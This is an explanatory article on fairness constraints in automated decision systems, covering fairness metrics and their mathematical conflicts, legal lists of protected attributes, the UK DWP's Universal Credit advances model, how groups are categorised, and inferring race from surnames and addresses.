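# Choosing protected attributes and fairness tolerances in deployed systems

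## Fairness constraints and the decisions that come before them

A fairness constraint requires that some statistic about a decision system's results differ between groups of people by no more than a stated amount. Lenders, employers, courts and welfare offices use software to score people, and a constraint gives them something to measure where the law often imposes only a general duty not to discriminate. The groups are defined by a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, across which the operator has to compare results. The statistic is the fairness metric, and the largest gap allowed is the tolerance. Somebody has to choose the attribute, metric and tolerance before testing can start, and a different choice can make the same system fail instead of pass.

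Most such systems make a prediction and then apply a decision rule, a structure described in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025). A model uses what the operator knows about a person to predict something the operator cannot yet know, such as whether the person will repay a loan. The simplest decision rule is a single cut-off for everybody, called the operating threshold, and the system acts on every case that scores above it.

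### One table and five metrics

A hypothetical welfare office screens 2,000 applications, half from group A and half from group B. Its system flags every application above the operating threshold for an investigator to look into. If the office later checks all 2,000 by hand, it will know which ones contained an error. It can then fill in a confusion table, which sorts applicants by what the system did and what it should have done.

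| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error, flagged (true positive) | 300 | 150 |
| Error, not flagged (false negative) | 100 | 50 |
| No error, flagged (false positive) | 200 | 100 |
| No error, not flagged (true negative) | 400 | 700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Errors are twice as common in group A: 400 applications in 1,000 contain one, against 200 in group B. These shares, 40% and 20%, are the base rates. The common metrics all come from dividing one part of the table by another:

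- Selection rate: everyone flagged, out of the whole group. Group A 50%, group B 25%.
- False positive rate: people wrongly flagged, out of everyone whose application had no error. Group A 200 of 600, or 33.3%; group B 100 of 800, or 12.5%.
- False positive share: people wrongly flagged, out of the whole group. Group A 20%, group B 10%.
- False discovery rate: people wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged. Group A 200 of 500, group B 100 of 250, so 40% in both.
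- False negative rate: errors the system missed, out of all applications with an error. Group A 100 of 400, group B 50 of 200, so 25% in both.

The office can truthfully report that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, but among applicants who made no mistake, those in group A are more than two and a half times as likely to face an investigator as those in group B.

Fairness metrics also disagree in real systems. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained confusion tables for a welfare screening model that the city of Amsterdam had built. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first version flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58% of Dutch ones. The false positive rate (43.88% against 25.86%) and the false positive share (17.68% against 13.70%) were also higher for non-Dutch applicants, but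 the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants (39.60% against 33.33%). The city settled on the false positive share.

The appropriate fairness metric depends partly on what happens to a person who is flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to further review, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone.

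For a clinical score that a physician reads, the same work recommends calibration, which means that a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of the outcome in every group.

Equal selection rates suit hiring or admissions, where an institution may want, or be legally required, to take the same proportion of people from each group. They fit badly when the system is meant to find something that is more common in one group than another. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, pointed out that equal selection rates then rule out even a perfect predictor. In the welfare example, a system that made no mistakes would flag 400 people in group A and 200 in group B, and so fail the equal-rates requirement. Hardt and colleagues instead proposed equalised odds, which requires false positive rates and false negative rates to each be equal across groups. A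 perfect system always meets this requirement.

### The general form of a constraint

Whatever the metric, engineers can write the task in one line:

minimise error(h) subject to |m(group i) − m(group j)| ≤ τ for every pair of groups i and j

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) uses this form with the false negative rate as the metric. Someone has to make a decision about each symbol in the form.

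The letter h stands for the decision system, so someone has to specify which models and thresholds can change. "Error" needs weights, because a missed case and a wrongful flag rarely do equal harm. Wu and colleagues contrast cancer screening, where a missed tumour is far worse than an unnecessary second test, with credit cards, where they think refusing a deserving applicant does more social harm than lending to someone who cannot repay. The letter m stands for the fairness metric and the set of people on whom the operator computes it. The groups i and j depend on the protected attribute and on how the operator divides people by it. The Greek letter τ (tau) is the tolerance. Its size matters, and so does whether it is expressed as a difference or a ratio.

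Comparing every pair of groups is also a choice. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) instead compares each group with the overall average. If each group may differ from the average by up to five points, two groups on opposite sides of it may differ from each other by up to ten.

Mitigation is any change an operator makes to meet the constraint, and it can happen at three points. Before training, engineers can alter the data, for instance by giving some past cases more weight. During training, they can add the constraint, or a penalty for breaking it, to the objective the model optimises. After training, they can adjust the model's outputs without changing the model, often by setting a separate operating threshold for each group.

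*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the trade-offs between altering the data, changing the training and adjusting the outputs. Altering the data works with almost any model but may destroy useful patterns. Changing the training usually gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but it limits engineers to particular kinds of model. Adjusting the outputs avoids retraining, so it suits systems already in use. However, Agarwal and colleagues note that it generally requires the operator to know each person's protected attribute when making a decision. Many operators do not have that information.

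### Why the metrics conflict

It would be convenient to require equality on every metric and skip the argument about which one to use. Arithmetic prevents this when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an identity that holds for any confusion table. Writing p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate, FDR for the false discovery rate and FNR for the false negative rate, it is:

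FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

In the welfare example, the last two factors are the same for both groups because the false discovery and false negative rates match. Only p/(1 − p) differs, at 0.4/0.6 for group A and 0.2/0.8 for group B, a ratio of about 2.7. The false positive rates (33.3% and 12.5%) have the same ratio. Retraining cannot remove this gap while the other two rates stay equal across the groups and above zero, unless the base rates change or the system flags nobody.

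Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings could be true because 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended. Putting those base rates into the identity gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, even with equal false negative rates. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed fewer of the Black defendants who did reoffend.

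Setting a separate threshold for each group changes which metrics differ between the groups but doesn't resolve the conflict. Suppose the welfare office keeps group B's threshold unchanged and raises group A's until the two groups match on one chosen metric. The counts below are again invented, but they follow a plausible pattern in which a higher threshold removes wrongful flags faster than correct ones.

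| | A, original threshold | A, equal false positive share | A, equal false positive rate | A, equal selection rate | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 300 | 250 | 225 | 200 | 150 |
| Wrongful flags | 200 | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 33.3% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| False positive share | 20% | 10% | 7.5% | 5% | 10% |
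| False discovery rate | 40% | 28.6% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 50% | 25% |

Each adjustment closes one gap and opens others. Once selection rates match, an error-free applicant in group B is more likely to be investigated than one in group A, which reverses the original complaint. Matching the false positive share spares 100 people in group A a needless investigation but lets 50 more errors through. Whether that is an improvement also depends on how needless investigations are weighed against missed errors, which can't be determined from the table.

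Some pairs of metrics are mathematically compatible, but only under conditions few would accept. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that equal selection rates and equal false discovery rates together require the system to detect true cases at rates inversely proportional to the base rates. The welfare office would have to find twice as large a share of the errors in group B as in group A.

The conflict also holds for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that a score can be calibrated in each group and also have equal averages across groups for people with the same true outcome only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Even approximately meeting all these conditions requires data close to one of those two cases.

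Researchers dispute how much this limits practitioners. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners seldom need exact equality. They found that when a small gap is allowed, many models can meet several "incompatible" constraints at once, even if base rates differ moderately. This was easier still when the system could select only a few people. The welfare table suggests one reason. If the office could investigate only a tenth as many people, and correct and wrongful flags fell in proportion, the false positive rates would be 3.3% and 1.25%. That gap of about two points would pass many tolerances, but error-free applicants in group A would still face more than two and a half times the risk of being wrongly flagged. Bell and colleagues are therefore right that the theorem need not prevent a system from passing several tests, but passing them can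 leave the ratio between the groups' error rates unchanged.

Another way to make the fairness metrics compatible is to change the groups' base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who respond to rewards, which lets a designer equalise the groups' behaviour. In some cases the designer must attach different stakes to the same decision for each group, which many people would regard as unfair in itself.

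Even with a longer list of fairness criteria, people still have to decide which comparisons matter. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if the data of two groups differ at all, a system can satisfy any finite list of criteria from a broad class and still violate another one. This holds even when the groups have equal base rates, and a version of the theorem covers criteria that allow a tolerance. The theorem guarantees only that a violated criterion exists, and it might be one that nobody has a moral reason to care about.

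### The decisions in order

An operator who wants to apply a constraint therefore has six things to settle first.

1. Which attributes to check. An office that compares results by ethnicity alone learns nothing direct about disability.
2. How to sort people into categories. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, measured a gap in error rates of 1.000, the largest possible, for one model trained on COMPAS data. Without the very small groups, among them seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, the gap was 0.296.
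3. Which metric to compare. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, the original welfare system just passes on false positive share and fails on false positive rate.
4. Which population to compare. The selection rates of 50% and 25% are shares of applicants. If group A has 4,000 residents in the city and group B has 2,000, the office flags 12.5% of the residents in each group, and the gap disappears.
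5. How large a gap to tolerate, and whether to express it as a difference or a ratio.
6. What happens on failure. The operator might withdraw the system, retrain it, move its thresholds or merely publish the result. If nobody has fixed this in advance, the operator can still revise the metric or the tolerance after seeing the numbers.

A system can pass the resulting constraint and still leave some people worse off than before. Narla applied an output adjustment to a model that predicted loan defaults. The original model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.778 times as often as those in the highest. After the adjustment, the ratio was 0.973, close enough to parity to pass a check of the ratio alone. But predicted defaults had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, when only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. The adjustment also changed the objective used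 to set the thresholds, so the constraint may not account for the whole rise. The following sections explain how each of the six decisions can lead to results like this, beginning with the choice of attributes.

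## Which attributes count as protected, and who decides

Operators can't check every way in which people differ, so every fairness constraint uses a short list of attributes. Legislatures wrote most of the familiar lists, and scholars have since tried to explain what the listed attributes have in common, partly to settle whether others should be added. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, groups their answers into four reasons for protecting an attribute: people cannot change it, it is irrelevant to the decision, it has a history of disadvantage, or it marks a socially salient group, meaning one that society already notices and treats differently.

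### Four reasons and their exceptions

On the traditional view, nobody should lose out because of something they did not choose and cannot change. This fits caste, which people inherit, and age, although hardly anyone objects to a minimum working age. Some disabilities result from a person's own choices, such as liver disease after years of drinking, and the law may protect those people too. Becoming a parent is often a choice, but it would be unreasonable to make people stay childless to get a job. Poverty and poor language skills are harder to classify, because people can sometimes escape them, but rarely before their next job interview. This view is also too broad. Wachter cites the legal scholar Patrick Shin, who argues that an employer who judged people on their zodiac sign or singing ability would not be discriminating in the legal sense, even though nobody chooses either.

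Irrelevance alone doesn't explain which attributes the law protects. Race has no bearing on how well somebody does a job, but an employer could still save money by turning down a Black applicant because racist customers would go elsewhere, or a woman because she might take maternity leave. The law forbids both refusals, yet it generally lets private firms use criteria as irrelevant as the first letter of a name. Wachter adds that machine learning makes relevance almost useless as a test, because if a model finds that people who like the colour green repay their loans, the colour becomes relevant.

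Shin thinks the only trait the protected groups share is a history of serious injustice, which plainly covers caste and disability but not left-handedness. The legal philosopher Tarunabh Khaitan would also include groups without a long history of injustice, provided their disadvantage is substantial, likely to last and usually felt in more than one part of life. Poverty would have a good claim under that test. But the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act stops employers and health insurers from using people's genetic information, even though carriers of risky genes were never a traditionally stigmatised group.

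That Act also fits poorly with the view that discrimination must involve a socially salient group. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen calls a group salient if perceived membership matters to how people interact across a wide range of social contexts. People with bushy eyebrows are not a salient group. Castes in India are, although a surname that reveals a person's caste to one colleague may mean nothing to another. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson rejects the salience requirement and argues that an employer who hires by eye colour is discriminating, even if no one thinks of brown-eyed people as a group.

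Applied to six attributes, the four reasons give different answers:

| | Cannot be changed | Irrelevant to decisions | History of disadvantage | Socially salient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes, but everyone ages | Often, but not for child labour | Mixed | Yes |
| Disability | Usually | Depends on the task and on adjustments | Yes | Yes |
| Caste | Yes | Almost always | Yes | Where people recognise it |
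| Parenthood | Not once a child is born | Usually | Mainly for mothers | In work and housing |
| Poverty | Hard to escape | Not for lending | Yes | Usually |
| Language ability | Slowly | Depends on the job | Varies by language | Often |

Several of these entries are debatable, but caste has the strongest claim on almost any reading, yet most Western lists omit it. Age has a less consistent claim, yet it appears on many of them. The theories therefore explain the lists only loosely. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, describe the choice of grounds as political rather than technical. They compare the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted in 1950, with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, adopted in 2000. The Charter added disability, age, sexual orientation and genetic features, probably because opinion had changed.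 They think socio-economic status may gradually gain similar recognition.

### Closed and open lists

In a closed list, the legislature names every protected attribute. US federal law has several such lists, which differ by field. In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and separate statutes add disability and age for people 40 and over. The Fair Housing Act protects families with children under 18, but Title VII has no equivalent for parents. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects applicants whose income comes from public assistance, which is about as close as these laws come to protecting the poor. A company that wants to copy the legal list therefore has to choose the one that applies to its decision, such as hiring, housing or lending.

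The UK's Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected attributes: race, sex, sexual orientation, religion or belief, age, disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Caste is not on the list, but an employment appeal tribunal held in 2014 that it could sometimes fall under ethnic origin. In 2018 the government chose to rely on the courts instead of adding caste to the Act.

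Article 14 of the European Convention, by contrast, prohibits discrimination "on any ground such as" those in a list of examples ending with "other status". The examples include language, property, birth and social origin, but not age or disability. The Equality Act and Article 14 therefore name almost opposite sets of the six attributes in the table.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the European Court of Human Rights interprets the open-ended term "other status" in light of the listed examples, so it does not cover every difference between people. The court demands "very weighty" reasons for differences in treatment based on ethnicity, sex or sexual orientation. It is more lenient about immigration status, partly because it regards migration as a choice.

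Section 15 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of Canada's constitution, names race, national or ethnic origin, colour, religion, sex, age and disability, and courts can add "analogous grounds". In *Corbiere* (1999), the Supreme Court described these as characteristics that people cannot change or can change only with unacceptable harm to their identity. Courts have accepted sexual orientation, marital status and citizenship. Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal refused to add poverty in 2009, but Quebec's legislature had already put "social condition" into the province's human rights law.

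The main argument for a closed list is certainty. An employer or lender can see in advance what the law forbids, and a claimant whose attribute is on the list does not have to prove that it should be protected. Courts can build similar certainty under an open list, but only as suitable cases reach them.

People go unprotected when their disadvantage is not on the list of protected attributes. Wachter describes how the EU's Court of Justice refused to treat sickness or obesity as grounds in their own right under the directive on equal treatment in employment. Obesity counts only if it amounts to a disability. The court has also declined to combine two listed grounds, age and sexual orientation, into a new one.

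Closed lists may also lead officials to reason in odd ways. EU directives mostly allow only specific exceptions to direct discrimination, which means treating people differently because of a listed attribute. They are more flexible about indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. Dutch law is structured similarly and had no public-health exception when the country's Equal Treatment Commission considered a ban on blood donation by sexually active gay men. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount that the commission decided the ban concerned sexual behaviour rather than orientation. That made it indirect discrimination, which the government was allowed to justify.

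### Should the law protect groups that algorithms create?

Both kinds of list cover only groups that somebody can name. But a model can sort people by how fast they scroll, which browser they use or some pattern in their clicks. Wachter calls the results "algorithmic groups" and includes familiar categories that have no legal protection, such as dog owners and video gamers. Insurers in the Netherlands, for example, have charged some customers more because their flat numbers contain a letter. Existing law can treat such a group as a proxy if it closely tracks ethnicity or sex, but Wachter is concerned with groups that do not.

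None of the four traditional reasons fits these groups well. They have no history of oppression, many last only briefly, and their members may not know they belong. Wachter argues for protecting them anyway:

1. Theories of discrimination law disagree about a great deal, but most of them aim to secure access to basic goods such as education, work, credit and housing, so that people can direct their own lives.
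2. People can plan for these goods only if decision criteria are stable, transparent, connected to the decision by evidence or at least intuition, and ethically acceptable.
3. Algorithmic groups tend to fail these conditions. The criteria may be secret, vague or constantly changing. They may rely on involuntary signals such as eye movements, or on patterns for which no human concept exists.
4. A person cannot influence membership of such a group, so in practice it is as fixed as a characteristic acquired at birth. Wachter calls this artificial immutability.
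5. The law is already suspicious of decisions based on characteristics that people cannot control.
6. It should therefore extend that suspicion to algorithmic groups, and ask in each case whether their use is justified.

Publishing the criteria would not be enough, on this view, because an applicant who learns that software tracks eye movements still cannot control them.

The fifth step is the weakest. Applicants cannot control how many other people apply or their own singing ability, and Wachter accepts that the law does not protect every unchosen trait. The conclusion is therefore only that operators should justify using these groups, which leaves open how often they could.

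A more practical objection is that nobody can enforce an unlimited list of protected groups. Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), describes even the existing rules on indirect discrimination as open-ended standards that give no clear answer in many cases. An unlimited list would make this much worse. If an auditor tested 200 characteristics that made no difference, about ten would still show a gap by chance at the usual 5% significance level. A fairness constraint also needs a comparison group, and Wachter concedes that there may not be a suitable one for people who share a clicking pattern.

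This objection defeats the proposal to add algorithmic groups to the attributes an operator must compare. It is much weaker against Wachter's other proposal, a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require an operator to show in advance that its data are an acceptable and relevant basis for the decision and that its methods are accurate. An insurer would have to justify its use of flat numbers, and no one would first need to decide whether residents of flat 4A are a protected group.

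### How operators choose in practice

Many operators copy their list of protected attributes from a statute, and few start from a theory of discrimination. A copied list omits whatever the statute omits. New York City's audit law for hiring software, for instance, requires comparisons by sex and by race or ethnicity but not by age or disability.

Others check whatever attributes their database contains. Age is usually there because forms ask for a date of birth. Ethnicity, religion and health are often missing, in part because EU data protection law restricts their collection. The available tools narrow the choice further. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, note that most fairness measures handle only one attribute, usually with two values.

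Developers of general-purpose models often have no applicants to compare, so they use a standard benchmark, whose designers have already chosen the attributes. One widely used benchmark is BBQ, a set of questions that researchers at New York University wrote about social biases in the United States. It covers nine categories, including age, religion, nationality and physical appearance, but not caste.

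### Caste in tests of language models

Researchers have recently built tests that include caste. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) adapts the BBQ approach, in which a model reads about people from different groups and answers a question about them. In the ambiguous version, the text does not contain the answer, so the model should decline to choose. Some questions state a person's group, while others only hint at it through associated characteristics. A score of zero means the model's answers do not lean towards the stereotype.

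Caste produced the highest average score of any attribute among the open-weight models, at 0.60 for ambiguous questions with hints. Individual models ranged from 0.49 (Qwen2.5-7B) to 0.71 (Llama-3.3-70B). Two small commercial models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, did better but still scored 0.23 and 0.15. Llama-3.1-8B still scored 0.48 on ambiguous questions that named the caste. When the text contained the answer, scores with hints fell to between 0.03 and 0.14, which suggests that the models rely on caste stereotypes mainly when they have to guess.

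*AMBEDKAR* (2025) found a related pattern by asking models to fill in missing words in sentences. DeepSeek V3 favoured dominant castes such as Brahmin and Bania, and under-represented marginalised ones such as Valmiki and Chamar. Neither study measured decisions about real people, so the size of any harm in a deployed hiring or lending system is unknown. But a developer who tested these models only on BBQ's nine categories would have had no reason to check for caste bias.

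*IndiCASA* (2025), a benchmark designed for India, covers caste, religion, disability, gender and socioeconomic status. Caste and socioeconomic status are not listed as protected characteristics in the UK's Equality Act.

### The UK's model for welfare advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had a statutory list of protected attributes but tested for very few of them. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. A machine-learning model scores these requests for fraud risk, and staff review those it flags as high-risk.

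The DWP assessed the model's fairness in February 2024 but did not initially publish the results. The legal charity Public Law Project complained in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the department's annual report mentioned only that the results did not raise immediate concerns. The charity later obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis showed statistically significant disparities for every "protected characteristic" the DWP had analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality.

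The DWP published a new assessment in July 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering requests from April 2024 to March 2025. This time it counted only age as tested, leaving the other eight of the Equality Act's nine characteristics, including race, sex and disability, unmeasured. Claimants can skip the equality questions on their application, and the DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of them have answered. The response rate among claimants whom the model had referred was below that threshold.

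The DWP still reported results by nationality, by reported illness and by whether the claim came from a couple, but it now described all three as "non-protected" and warned against using them as proxies for protected characteristics. This was reasonable for two of them, since couples who claim together need not be married and an illness may not meet the legal definition of disability. The DWP classed nationality as non-protected because, it said, the Equality Act mentions nationality without making it a protected characteristic. However, section 9 of the Act defines race as including nationality, so the DWP had labelled part of a protected characteristic as non-protected.

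The results below are ratios, so 1 means no difference from the comparison group. A referral was "correct" if staff then refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
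| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Claimants aged 66 and over had a referral ratio of 49.24, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

The DWP regarded a result as good if both ratios lay on the same side of 1. Couples passed because the model referred them less often than single claimants and staff confirmed a smaller share of their referrals. But the confirmation ratio was far lower than the referral ratio. If more than about 21% of referrals of single claimants were correct, couples faced a higher risk of a needless referral than single people did. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as reliable as those of UK nationals but more than twice as common, so the share of them referred needlessly was also more than twice as high.

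A needless referral typically delayed payment by one day. The DWP decided that the model was still proportionate and promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It estimated that the model was about three times as good at finding fraud as random sampling. The total savings were small. The DWP told Parliament that the direct saving was under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests, but said its wider controls had prevented much larger losses.

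Campaigners interpret the same attributes differently. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* treats nationality, relationship status and reported illness as proxies for ethnicity, marital status and disability. It also reports disparities in several of the DWP's pilot models. The July 2025 assessment covered only the advances model, the one machine-learning model the DWP had deployed at scale.

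The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, closed its inquiry into the nationality question in August 2026. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) accepted the DWP's assurance, based partly on classified information, that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor, and concluded that EU citizens were at no increased risk of disadvantage. But a model can refer foreign nationals more often without using nationality, because other inputs may act as proxies, and the DWP's own figures showed that this model did refer them more often. EU citizens might have fared better than other foreign nationals, or retraining might have closed the gap, but the IMA cited no figures showing either.

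## How an attribute becomes a set of measured groups

An operator that has chosen to check ethnicity still has to pick a set of categories, assign each person in its data to one, and decide how to handle very small categories and people whose category it doesn't know. For age, it also has to choose the cutoffs between groups. Any of these choices can change the measured gap even though the system's decisions stay the same.

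### Merging and dividing groups

The available categories limit which disparities an operator can find. The US government long counted people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) point out in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* that such categories are of little use for studying discrimination against people in this group. A 2024 revision of the federal standard added a separate category, but older data lack it.

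Merging categories loses information in the same way. Suppose a welfare office flags applications from three ethnic groups, with these invented results:

| | Applicants | Flagged | Selection rate | Gap from group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | |
| Group D | 200 | 80 | 40% | +15 points |
| Group E | 200 | 20 | 10% | −15 points |
| D and E merged as "other" | 400 | 100 | 25% | 0 |

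The two gaps cancel out because they run in opposite directions. The merged rate also depends on the sizes of the groups. If D had 100 applicants and E had 300, it would be 17.5%. The office would then report that "other" applicants did better than group C, although it still flagged 40% of group D.

Researchers often merge or drop groups. The COMPAS court data sort defendants into six racial categories. Simson and colleagues reviewed 69 publications that used these data and could reconstruct how 59 of them handled race. Of those, 38 dropped some groups, 20 merged some, and one kept all six. Fifty-three of the 59 ended up with only two groups, and none of the publications that altered the categories kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups. The review covers work published up to 2021, but a further check of papers from 2023 found similar practices. The review offers no direct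 evidence about deployed systems, though companies often borrow methods tested this way.

Small groups give noisy results, which is a respectable reason to drop them. In a group of seven, one person moves the selection rate by 14 percentage points. If the operator reports the largest gap between any two groups, each extra small group makes a large gap more likely to appear by chance. Duong and Conrad describe this upward bias for subgroups in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes*, and the same arithmetic applies to any long list of small groups. This bias probably explains much of the fall in the COMPAS gap when Narla left out the smallest groups. But an operator that drops a group won't notice if its system treats that group badly. It could instead keep the group and publish the uncertainty, as Simson and colleagues recommend, or combine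 several years of results.

Age has no natural categories. Suppose the office flags 30% of its 200 applicants under 25, 10% of the 600 aged 25 to 59, and 30% of the 200 aged 60 or over. Comparing the middle group with everyone else gives a gap of 20 points. Comparing the under-25s with everyone older gives a gap of 15 points. If half of the middle group and half of its flagged applicants are under 40, splitting all the applicants at 40 gives 18% on both sides and no gap.

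Simson and colleagues found three ways of splitting age into two groups across nine publications that used the same Portuguese bank's telemarketing records. The publications also used different versions of the data and different protected attributes, which made seven setups in all. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models under each setup and ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness. Across setups, the performance rankings had an average correlation of 0.75, but the fairness rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04. Knowing which model was fairest in one setup therefore gave almost no indication of which was fairest in another. Age cut-offs were only part of the cause, since some setups compared people by job or marital status.

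Some of the groups in this literature may not be identifiable from the data. Ten of 22 publications on German Credit, another popular dataset, reported extracting people's sex from a column that does not contain the necessary information.

### One model with 28 scores

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) measured how far such choices can move the score of an unchanged model. In *One Model Many Scores*, they used US census data to predict who has public health insurance, and trained 61,440 versions of the model. They then evaluated each version in 28 ways, by combining three choices:

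- whether to compare white people with everyone else, or to compare all racial groups and report the largest gap;
- whether to leave certain racial groups out of the test data;
- which of seven populations to test on, such as everyone, citizens only or residents of Los Angeles.

The fairness metric was the gap in true positive rates or the gap in false positive rates, whichever was larger, and ranged from 0 (no gap) to 1. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 when the researchers kept all groups separate and tested on everyone, but it could also score 0.

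These figures combine the effects of all three choices, including the change of population, so they don't show the effect of merging groups alone. Very small groups probably also produce many of the extreme scores, since the smallest racial category made up only 0.01% of the training data. The result is still a serious warning about audits that report a single score, because an operator that wanted to pass could try all 28 evaluations and publish the best one, which the researchers call fairness hacking.

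### People whose group is unknown

Many people leave equality questions blank. When too many claimants do, the DWP leaves that characteristic out of its analysis. Other operators exclude the people who didn't answer and analyse the rest. Excluding them is safe only if the system treats them much like the members of their group who did answer.

Suppose groups F and G each have 1,000 applicants. The office flags 400 people in group F and 250 in group G, a true gap of 15 points. Everyone in group G states their ethnicity, but 400 people in group F do not, and the office flags 250 of those 400. It therefore sees 150 flags among the 600 known members of group F, or 25%, and reports no gap. The office could still have noticed a problem, because it flagged 62.5% of the people who skipped the question and only 25% of those who answered.

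### Inferring race from a surname and an address

US law generally stops lenders from asking about race on applications for credit cards and car loans, so regulators and companies often estimate it. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a version of which Meta has used to check its housing advertisements. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Look up the surname in census tables. Suppose 60% of people with this name are white, 30% are Black and 10% belong to other groups.
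2. Look up the neighbourhood. Suppose it is home to 2 of every 100,000 white people in the country, 20 of every 100,000 Black people and 4 of every 100,000 others.
3. Multiply the figures for each group: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, 0.3 × 20 = 6 and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.
4. Divide each result by their total, 7.6. This person has a 16% chance of being white, a 79% chance of being Black and a 5% chance of belonging to another group.

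The method takes P(race | surname, place) to be proportional to P(race | surname) × P(place | race). This assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is independent of where they live.

The operator can use these probabilities to give each person a single label if one probability passes a cut-off, or to weight each person across the groups. The person above would count as Black with a cut-off of 50%, but would drop out of the analysis with a cut-off of 80%. With weighting, the same person would count as 0.79 of a Black applicant and 0.16 of a white one.

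*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) showed that both approaches can give the wrong gap. In one of its examples, a lender approves all 100 applicants from a rich neighbourhood and none of the 100 from a poor one. Group X makes up 70% of the applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 30% in the poor one, and group Y makes up the rest. The true approval rates are 70% for X and 30% for Y. But if an auditor labels everyone by the larger group in their neighbourhood, the measured rates are 100% and 0%. The errors all widen the gap, because the members of group Y whom the auditor mistakes for X are the ones who got loans.

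Weighting gives the right answer here only because approval depends on neighbourhood alone. Suppose the lender also favours group X within each neighbourhood. In the rich neighbourhood, it approves 63 of 70 applicants from X and 18 of 30 from Y. In the poor one, it approves 12 of 30 from X and 14 of 70 from Y.

| | True gap | Estimate from labels | Estimate from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval depends only on neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
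| Lender also favours X within neighbourhoods | 43 points | 55 points | 22 points |

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million real mortgage applications for which lenders had recorded applicants' race. Labelling overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the labelling cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement larger. The public records omit surnames, so the study tested inference from location alone, not full BISG. Earlier researchers had found that BISG also tended to overstate gaps, which made it controversial after regulators relied on it in a case that ended in a $98 million fine for a car-loan company.

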